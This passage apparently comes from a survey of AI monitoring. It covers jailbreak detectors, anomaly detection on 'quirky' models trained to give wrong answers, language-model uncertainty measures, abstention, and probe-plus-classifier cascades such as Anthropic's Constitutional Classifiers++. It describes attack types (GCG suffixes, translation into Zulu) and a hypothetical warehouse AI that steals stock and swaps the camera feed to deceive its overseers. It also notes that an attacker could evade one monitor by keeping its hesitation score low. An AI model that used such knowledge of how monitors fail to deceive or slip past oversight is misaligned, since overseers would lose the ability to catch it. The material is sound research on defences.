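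A detector that looks only at framing should work just as well for kinds of goal that are missing from its reference prompts. Farzam and colleagues tested this by leaving whole categories, such as fraud, out of those prompts. For the version with a chosen layer, accuracy on the new categories fell for five of the eight models and rose for three. The largest fall, from 94% to 65%, was for the model with the best original result. The detector evidently does not fully separate goal from framing.

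The benchmark includes some harmless prompts with odd framings. One asks a film consultant to describe how a character protects creative work from piracy, in the same style as the jailbreaks. Such prompts are useful for checking that FrameShield doesn't flag all fiction. But the benchmark consists of requests of this general type, so its accuracy figures don't show how often FrameShield would flag a harmless message in a rare language or a long piece of code. Either could produce unusual activations for reasons unrelated to an attack.

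### Following a prompt through the layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that tracks how a prompt's neighbours change as the language model processes it. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, none of which are jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, this average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. It is higher when harmful prompts are among the closest.

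An ordinary prompt tends to have low values at every layer. A jailbreak hides a harmful request in text that disguises it, and its activations often start near those of harmful prompts and move towards those of harmless ones in later layers. MTK learns what sequences of values harmless prompts produce and flags unusual sequences. It uses an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that become isolated after only a few splits as anomalies.

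MTK's average AUROC was 0.94 across four language models and ten kinds of jailbreak. It had the best result of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. For a monitor, performance at low false alarm rates matters more than AUROC, and Zhang and colleagues report it for GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters found by automated search. The last column below applies their rates to the earlier hypothetical service, which receives 999,000 harmless messages a day.

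| False alarm rate | GCG attacks caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 999 |
| 1% | 74% | 9,990 |
| 2.5% | 90% | 24,975 |
| 5% | 93% | 49,950 |

The service's reviewers can read 20,000 messages a day, so they could handle the 1% setting with time to spare. If all 1,000 harmful messages were GCG attacks, the reviewers would see 740 of them, or 74%, compared with the 60% assumed in the earlier example. This holds only if the service's harmless messages trigger alarms at the same rate as the test prompts.

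Zhang and colleagues examined in detail one kind of unusual but harmless prompt, those with alarming words, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of the prompts with alarming words. An older detector, HSF, flagged 32%, and SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55%.

Two choices made this test easier for MTK. First, a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of the same kind as those in the test and came from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues gave the competing detectors similar examples too, which reduced their false alarms but usually made them miss more attacks, so the examples don't explain the whole difference. Second, Zhang and colleagues left out prompts that the language model itself refused to answer, arguing that no detector using the model's internal state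 could recognise those as harmless. A company using the detector would still have to deal with such prompts.

Rare languages appear only among the harmful prompts. One of the ten attacks translates the request into Zulu, and MTK's AUROC on it was between 0.910 and 0.949. The harmless prompts came from general collections, not from ordinary Zulu messages. A detector that flagged all Zulu text could therefore score very well, but it would also send Zulu speakers' harmless messages for review. A fair test would compare harmful and harmless prompts in the same language. The reported results include neither that comparison nor a separate test on long code.

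### Misbehaviour without confusion

All these detectors look for something strange about the input or the model's response to it. But suppose an AI system manages a warehouse and reports every evening that the stock is complete. It normally does so because the stock is there. One evening it takes some of the stock, replaces the camera feed with an old recording and sends the usual report. The report and the footage look normal. The system isn't uncertain about what happened either, so a trigger based on its uncertainty would have nothing to detect.

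*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the approach mentioned earlier that flags outputs a model produces for abnormal reasons, is meant for such cases. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in 2022. A designer first records the model's internal activity on cases where its behaviour is known to be good, then flags later cases where the activity differs. The designer doesn't need to guess what might set off the bad behaviour.

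This only works if good and bad behaviour have different causes inside the model. A model that tells the truth only when it expects someone to check might use much the same reasoning when it lies, and the detector would have learned to treat that reasoning as normal. A harder task can also require new but honest reasoning, which would cause false alarms.

### Tests on quirky models

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a test for this. They trained *quirky* language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". The tasks include arithmetic, the populations of cities and whether a text is positive or negative. Because a quirky model has learned exactly which wrong answers to give for Bob, those errors don't come from confusion.

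Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found a weakness in that design. The detector's reference prompts all contained "Alice", so it could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The reference prompts used four Alice-like names and only easy questions, while the test prompts used twelve other names of each type and only hard questions. With one standard detector, this change improved detection on only one task and made it much worse on many. Some of the apparent success with the original names probably came from the names themselves.

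The new test also compares signals when a model errs without being confused. One detector measured uncertainty by suggesting an answer in the prompt and checking how far the model's own answer moved. On Mistral 7B, its average AUROC was 0.506, which is no better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance on the activations reached 0.816, and a method that compares how crowded the activations are around each point reached 0.846.

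Activations are only indirect evidence of a model's reasons, so Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each internal component influenced the final answer and looked for unusual patterns. This method was closer to the original idea, but it performed about as well as activations on Mistral (0.850 at best) and slightly worse on Llama 3.1 8B (0.730, compared with 0.762). Simply combining the two kinds of evidence didn't help.

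One result supports the idea that these detectors respond to reasons and not just to wrong answers. On some questions, Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer. The detectors distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's about as well on these questions as on the others. If these cases were escalated, an expert who saw only the answers would find nothing wrong, so the expert would also need a way to examine how the model reached them.

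The main finding, however, was that no detector worked across all models and tasks. The table shows the AUROC averaged over detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The population figures need some caution because Johnston and colleagues unintentionally used reference prompts whose correct answers were almost all "true" and test prompts whose correct answers were almost all "false". In some of the failures, the model had barely learned to treat Bob differently, so there was little to detect. The last row is harder to explain, because the models had clearly learned the quirky behaviour on that task and the detectors still performed at about chance.

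Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had found the opposite trend, that larger models made it easier to catch harmful requests with outlier detection. Two models are too few to show which trend will hold for stronger systems.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to deliberate deception. The quirky models follow simple faulty rules, and their training doesn't reward them for hiding this. Researchers at Anthropic had better results in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until they encounter a trigger. The researchers used a probe that separates two contrasting kinds of statement. When Johnston and colleagues adapted that method to the quirky models, using common misconceptions and correct statements, its AUROC was only 0.642 on Mistral.

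The best average AUROC rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama when the detector could also learn from unlabelled test cases. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a low-stakes setting, where operators can collect examples of bad behaviour as it occurs and use them to improve the detector. In the warehouse example, though, the detector needs to catch the first theft, when it would have only the records of honest evenings to learn from.

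## Experiments on whether language models know when they are wrong

The quirky models were trained to make their errors, so their uncertainty predicted those errors poorly. Ordinary errors may be different. If a language model shows some sign of doubt when it lacks the facts, a system can use that sign to decide which answers to escalate.

### Ways to measure a language model's uncertainty

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The confidence score that takes the least computation is the average probability of the tokens the model chose. This score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris, but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

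Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. *Semantic entropy* does this while ignoring differences in wording. With ten samples, it takes eleven times as much computation as a single answer, according to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

A designer with access to the model's activations can train a probe to predict whether an answer is right, but the training requires answers that someone has labelled right or wrong.

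Finally, the designer can ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. This method, called *verbal confidence*, works with any chatbot. In a related method, P(True), the designer shows the model its own answer and reads the probability it gives to the word "True". The conformal methods described earlier can set a threshold on any of these scores.

### Semantic entropy step by step

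Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. In their example, a model that has to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

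1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, whether they are all right or all make the same mistake. Like the answer-matching method described earlier, semantic entropy therefore can't catch a mistake the model repeats every time.

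The grouping can also cause false alarms. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put the two kinds of answer in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on token probabilities, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations were a main kind of error in the models they tested, which included Llama 2 and others of its generation.

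That may no longer be true. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets and found that standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. A score based on token probabilities did better on all seven, at 0.56 to 0.81. The main problem was that the model often repeated the same mistake across samples. When a question produced false answers, all the samples fell into one group between 39% of the time, on a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% of the time, on a set of financial summaries.

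Their way of grouping answers probably contributed to this. They converted each answer to a list of numbers and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, rather than checking whether two answers implied each other. A related score used the degree of similarity without forming groups. It raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so the grouping had evidently obscured differences between the answers.

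Token probabilities miss some of the same errors. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the false answers that fell into one group also had token probabilities that made them look more certain than the typical true answer. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, so the ranking of methods is less reliable than the finding that each method misses many errors.

### Stated confidence depends on the subject

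Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and had them state their confidence. The AUROC for using that confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, where the AUROC averaged 0.750, and least informative on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Differences within one model can be larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but scored 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. Someone who tested only the overall AUROC could escalate science answers more or less at random.

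The results also depend on how uncertainty is measured. For 20 of the models, Cacioli also had results from a test in which the model chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Performance on that test did not correlate with how informative a model's stated confidence was on the exam questions. For questions about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* found that stated confidence was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers, while methods that compare the meanings of several answers to the same question did best.

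Newer models often have a higher AUROC, but the reasons vary. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated an error of Opus 4.1, its average confidence was 81, compared with 89 for Opus 4.1. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but its average confidence was 91 on the questions that only it got wrong. Although the newer Gemma makes far fewer mistakes, a confidence threshold would miss many of those that remain.

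### Calibration of recent models

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. If a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, it is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to escalate.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards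 knowing more answers, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

A more direct measure is *expected calibration error*. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher values for the other models. At the highest level of confidence, where an automatic system would accept answers without review, the gap was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

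*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested more recent models on 41 questions about financial documents, running each question three times. In the harder version, the model had to find the relevant documents among many others. The table shows what would happen if a system escalated every answer with a stated confidence below 90.

| Model | Answers escalated | Errors among them | Answers accepted | Errors among them |
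|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 | 118 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 14 | 81 | 9 |

The two models were about equally accurate, but the rule would catch 4 of 26 errors for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 of 23 for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% on the accepted answers and was right on 81% of them. A higher threshold would escalate more of its answers, but would help only if answers with a stated confidence of, say, 99% are right more often than those at 97%.

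These figures depend on how the answers are graded. Across the study's six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. But the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation, and the share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading.

### Coding and long tasks

A small 2026 comparison covered 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' stated confidence was useful on structured question answering but barely useful on software engineering. With only two models and four benchmarks, the comparison was too small to establish the size of this difference, but other work on code suggests the same pattern.

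Token probabilities weakly indicate whether a model's code is correct. On one set of programming problems, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that CodeLlama's average token confidence was 0.962 for programs that passed their tests and 0.956 for those that failed. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, the AUROC is about 0.63. Averaging only the least confident tenth of the tokens gives 0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones, and an AUROC of about 0.68 under the same assumption. A program can fail because of one bad line, and averaging over all the tokens can hide low confidence in that line if the rest of the code is routine.

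In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. For each coding agent, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, and after reading the code with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC when looking for bugs |
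|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Reading the finished code did not improve the predictions and may have made them worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code draws attention away from how hard the task was. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the code failed.

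All three models were less overconfident when they looked for bugs. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates of success by about the same amount for good and bad code, so looking for bugs didn't improve the choice of what to escalate. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates produced much better calibration. Newer agents succeed more often, which narrows the gap between predicted and actual success even if their estimates separate successes from failures just as poorly.

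Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Accurate confidence at each step of a long task doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. That chance also depends on how often errors at different steps occur together. Suppose an agent takes two steps, states 90% confidence in each, and is right 90% of the time on each. The chance that both are right is 81% if errors are independent, 90% if the two steps always fail together, and 80% if they never do.

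One study tested agents built on four models over runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, when a mistake may already have affected many of the actions that followed it.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it scores best if it never abstains. Training that rewards answers the same way also encourages guessing.

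Suppose instead that a correct answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds (β + γ)/(α + β), which is another form of Chow's rule. With 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the cutoff is 50%. If abstaining earns 0.4, the cutoff rises to 70%.

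*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) put such a scoring scheme in the prompt without changing the model itself. The prompt also listed principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence, and included a request for a confidence score. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on questions about obscure facts.

| Method | Questions answered | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53% |
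| Permission to reply "I don't know" | 29% | 22% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% |

Telling models they could abstain had an erratic effect, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions with that prompt. I-CALM avoided this extreme. Averaged over three models, it was better than a confidence threshold at withholding wrong answers while keeping right ones, but the threshold was slightly better for GPT-5 mini.

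### Training and steering models to abstain

A model can be trained to decide when to abstain. One such method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for errors. Its results look better than those of a confidence threshold applied to the original model, but a lower error rate can come either from being able to answer more questions correctly or from choosing better when to abstain.

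In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by comparing methods that answered the same share of questions. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined using a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore about as good as the threshold at choosing when to abstain, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

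This suggested a simpler method, called TAPS, which trains the model only to be accurate and then uses a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. When a probe provided the confidence score, TAPS's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. The tests covered three open models and three sets of factual questions.

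An operator can also change the share of answers TAPS withholds by moving a threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed the share it withheld. But training for accuracy often weakened the model's confidence signals, so the designer had to retrain the probe. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need refitting after an update.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each response, they compared the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin something like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but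 it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse that choice. Even when the researchers multiplied the effect of the later components by 1,000, the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions they had answered before.

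A small classifier trained on the components' activations worked better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

### Correct, answerable and safe

An overseer may want to know whether an answer is correct, whether the question has an answer at all, and whether answering is safe. The overseer can't settle all three with a single score. Wagner, whose method of setting two separate limits appeared earlier, shows how much the first two differ. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 2B, where 0 is the average over the calibration questions.

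| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, but barely distinguishes between the latter two. A probe identifies the unanswerable questions but gives right and wrong answers nearly the same score. Across five models, the AUROC for detecting unanswerable questions was 0.54 to 0.67 using confidence and 0.97 to 0.99 using the probe.

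The probe's result is less impressive than it looks because the unanswerable questions in this dataset come from different sources than the answerable ones and use different vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore also used questions that people had posted on Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. On these, confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 and the probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, while the words-only classifier scored 0.59. The two properties are still distinct, but detecting a false assumption in an ordinary question is much harder than the first test suggested.

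A model told to check for false assumptions challenged sound questions as readily as faulty ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions the probe had flagged, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

The two failures also need different kinds of help. A stronger model may correct a wrong answer, but if the question is unanswerable, it would have to point out the false assumption or ask the user, as some agents in a later section do.

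Neither score measures safety, as the ransomware order in the first section showed. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing a harmful request, and cite evidence that refusals depend on a small, separate set of components.

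## Cascades that monitor language model traffic

A model's confidence in its answer doesn't measure harm, so a monitor needs a separate score, often from an activation probe. Research groups have tried escalating to an expert when the probe is uncertain, when its score indicates likely harm, and when another model predicts that the expert would do better.

### Escalating the middle of the score range

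McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for synthetic conversations generated by GPT-4o. Its average AUROC was above 0.91 on six other datasets, including clinical notes and records of tool use. It needed about a millionth of the computation of the language models they compared it with. But it would be too weak as the only monitor, because at a 1% false alarm rate it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

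The cascade built by McKenzie and colleagues scores conversations with a probe, sends those closest to the median score to a language model, and averages the two scores for each. If the probe gives 0.40 and the language model gives 0.90, the final score is 0.65. They also tried escalating the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's. Escalating the conversations near the median and averaging the scores gave the most consistent results.

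With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the expert, escalating 40% of conversations worked as well as running that model on all of them. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but the best ones came close with a fraction of the compute. Even adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which alone did worse than the probe, improved the combined result. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging the scores of two monitors that make different mistakes, which can help even if the second is no better than the first.

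A cascade like this finds high-stakes conversations, whether or not they are harmful. A patient's question about chest pain, for example, is high-stakes but legitimate. A company that wanted to block misuse would have to train the probe on a different label.

Google's cascade checks whether prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash seek help with cyberattacks. A language model decides the cases where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The band between the thresholds doesn't have to be symmetric. Kramár and colleagues compared systems by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. By this measure, the probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

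A cascade that deferred about 8% of queries to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But deferring 8% of queries of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every query. Either the deferred queries were shorter than average, which is possible in a test set with prompts of up to a million tokens, or the two figures come from different threshold settings.

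The confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings. Kramár and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best amount of deferral, although they think this did little harm because they varied only one parameter. The evidence that the cascade matched Flash at a small fraction of the cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat Flash.

Deferring more than the best number of queries to Flash raised the error again, because Flash did worse than the probe on the extra ones. Because the weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic so heavily, a system can lower it without catching more attacks.

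### Counting close calls

Most monitors get one final score from their probe, but *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of scores. It monitors *diffusion language models*, which start with a passage of blanks and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing one token at a time. A linear probe scores the model's activations at each step. Liu and colleagues call a step a *hesitation* if its score is close to the probe's dividing line between safe and unsafe.

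The number of hesitations determines which probe handles a prompt. One configuration has 32 steps and a threshold of 24 hesitations. A prompt with 10 hesitations stays with the linear probe, which classifies it by a majority vote over the steps. A prompt with 28 goes to a larger probe, which uses only the stretch of steps that contains the hesitations.

Liu and colleagues compared this trigger with two measures of the diffusion model's uncertainty about which words to write. Each signal escalated half the prompts, and they measured how much more accurate the larger probe was than the linear one on those prompts. The advantage was 12 to 14 percentage points with hesitations as the trigger and about 7 points with either measure of uncertainty about words. The monitor's uncertainty about its own decision was therefore a better guide to how much escalation would help than the uncertainty of the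 model it was monitoring.

The second stage is still only a probe, which limits the system's accuracy on unfamiliar data. On the dataset that supplied its training examples, one version was 89.8% accurate, about the same as a fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-1B (90.1%), a language model with over 2,000 times as many parameters. On two other datasets, Llama Guard was more accurate by about 3 to 6 percentage points. A language model may therefore be worth the extra computation when traffic is likely to change.

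Hesitations were also more common on adversarial prompts, which people or models designed to get past safety systems. Adversarial prompts made up 47% of the test set but 64% to 88% of the prompts the monitor escalated, depending on the model and the type of larger probe. Liu and colleagues conclude that the cascade is a targeted defence against attacks.

That conclusion goes too far. The prompts come from an existing dataset, and nobody wrote them to evade this monitor. Among prompts with no hesitations, 38% to 46% were adversarial, so many attacks stayed well below the threshold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that an attacker who keeps hesitation low could avoid the larger probe.

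### Escalating suspicious exchanges

A cascade triggered by suspicion can require both stages to agree before it raises an alarm. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, shows that if the two stages of this design make independent errors, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false alarm rates.

In the earlier hypothetical service, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 daily messages are harmful. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful messages with a 5% false alarm rate, it escalates 900 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones. If the second stage catches 90% with a 1% false alarm rate, it then flags 810 of those harmful messages and about 500 of the harmless ones. Running the second stage on all traffic would catch 900 harmful messages, but would raise 9,990 false alarms and require about 20 times as many second-stage checks.

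This gain disappears if both stages make the same mistakes, because the second stage then confirms the first one's false alarms. *Agentic Security* warns that this is likely when both stages are the same model with different prompts. A cascade also can't catch anything that its first stage misses.

Anthropic's monitor, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is the most thoroughly documented example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company arrived at the two-stage design. An earlier system checked prompts and responses separately. Its replacement, an *exchange classifier* that judged each response together with its prompt, was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute.

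To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller language model in front of the classifier. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but much of this reduction came from a newer version of the larger classifier, which used a third as much compute as the old one even without a cascade.

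The smaller model used a lot of compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33 units and runs on every exchange. Escalating 10% of exchanges to the larger classifier adds 0.10 units. The smaller model therefore accounts for 77% of the total of 0.43 units per exchange.

The final system replaces the smaller model with a linear probe on Claude's activations. The probe uses almost no computation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units. That is an eighth of the computation the first cascade used and about a fortieth of what the original exchange classifier used. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computing.

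When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues found that on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging two classifiers, although they tuned the weights for that comparison on the test data.

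For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, where its decisions didn't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. At those rates, the hypothetical service would have 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals a day. Its human reviewers can read only 20,000 messages, so a threshold this low is practical only because the expert is a machine.

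Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in an earlier paper on constitutional classifiers. Much of that improvement came before the cascade. In their own tests, the previous-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier but uses a small fraction of the compute.

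The topic of an exchange can also trigger a closer check. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems from 2025 in which a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second one that uses more compute then looks for harm. A student's question about cell division would get the second check, as would a question about biological weapons. This takes more compute than escalating only suspicious exchanges, but users should find it harder to evade by lying about their purpose, because the first stage doesn't assess purpose.

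OpenAI's more recent safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes scanning certain conversations in real time and blocking unsafe outputs as the model writes them. The company also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Any cascade that routes one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project spread over many requests that each look ordinary, and these systems address that gap.

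### Predicting whether the expert will help

A high or uncertain score doesn't show whether the expert would do better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore train a second probe to predict the value of escalation, the quantity that the optimal deferral rule compares with the cost of the expert. For an input x with correct label y, they define it as

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

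Each term is the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. Suppose the probe gives a message a 30% probability of being high-stakes and the expert gives it 90%. If the message is high-stakes, the value is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If it isn't, the value is 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, and accepting the expert's score would make the result worse.

The system can't calculate this for a new input because it doesn't know the correct label. Pona and colleagues calculated it for 1,380 labelled examples and trained the second probe to predict it from the monitored model's activations. The system, CTD, escalates an input if the predicted value exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold with the Learn then Test procedure, which here gives 90% confidence that the share of inputs escalated stays within a chosen limit. CTD can decide about each input as it arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' rule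 needs a batch of inputs to find the median.

Two examples show how the median rule can go wrong. Both come from batches of 128 inputs with a 20% budget, so the rule escalates about 25 inputs per batch.

- **A wrist scan.** A medical report described an MRI scan of a wrist, and its correct label was low-stakes. The probe gave it a score of 0.051, which was right, while the expert was almost certain that it was high-stakes. The report ranked 24th for uncertainty, so the median rule escalated it and got a worse answer. CTD predicted a value of −0.66 and kept the probe's decision. The true value was −0.95.
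- **Damage to a car.** A user asked a chatbot how to damage someone's car, and the correct label was high-stakes. The probe confidently labelled the conversation low-stakes, and the expert labelled it correctly. The conversation ranked 100th for uncertainty, so the median rule left the mistake in place. CTD escalated it, for a value of about 1.

A score of 0.051 wouldn't normally count as uncertain. It ranked so high because the probe gave many inputs very low scores, which put the median close to 0.051, so the wrist scan is evidence against the median rule in particular. The car conversation is a problem for any rule based on the probe's uncertainty, because the probe was confidently wrong.

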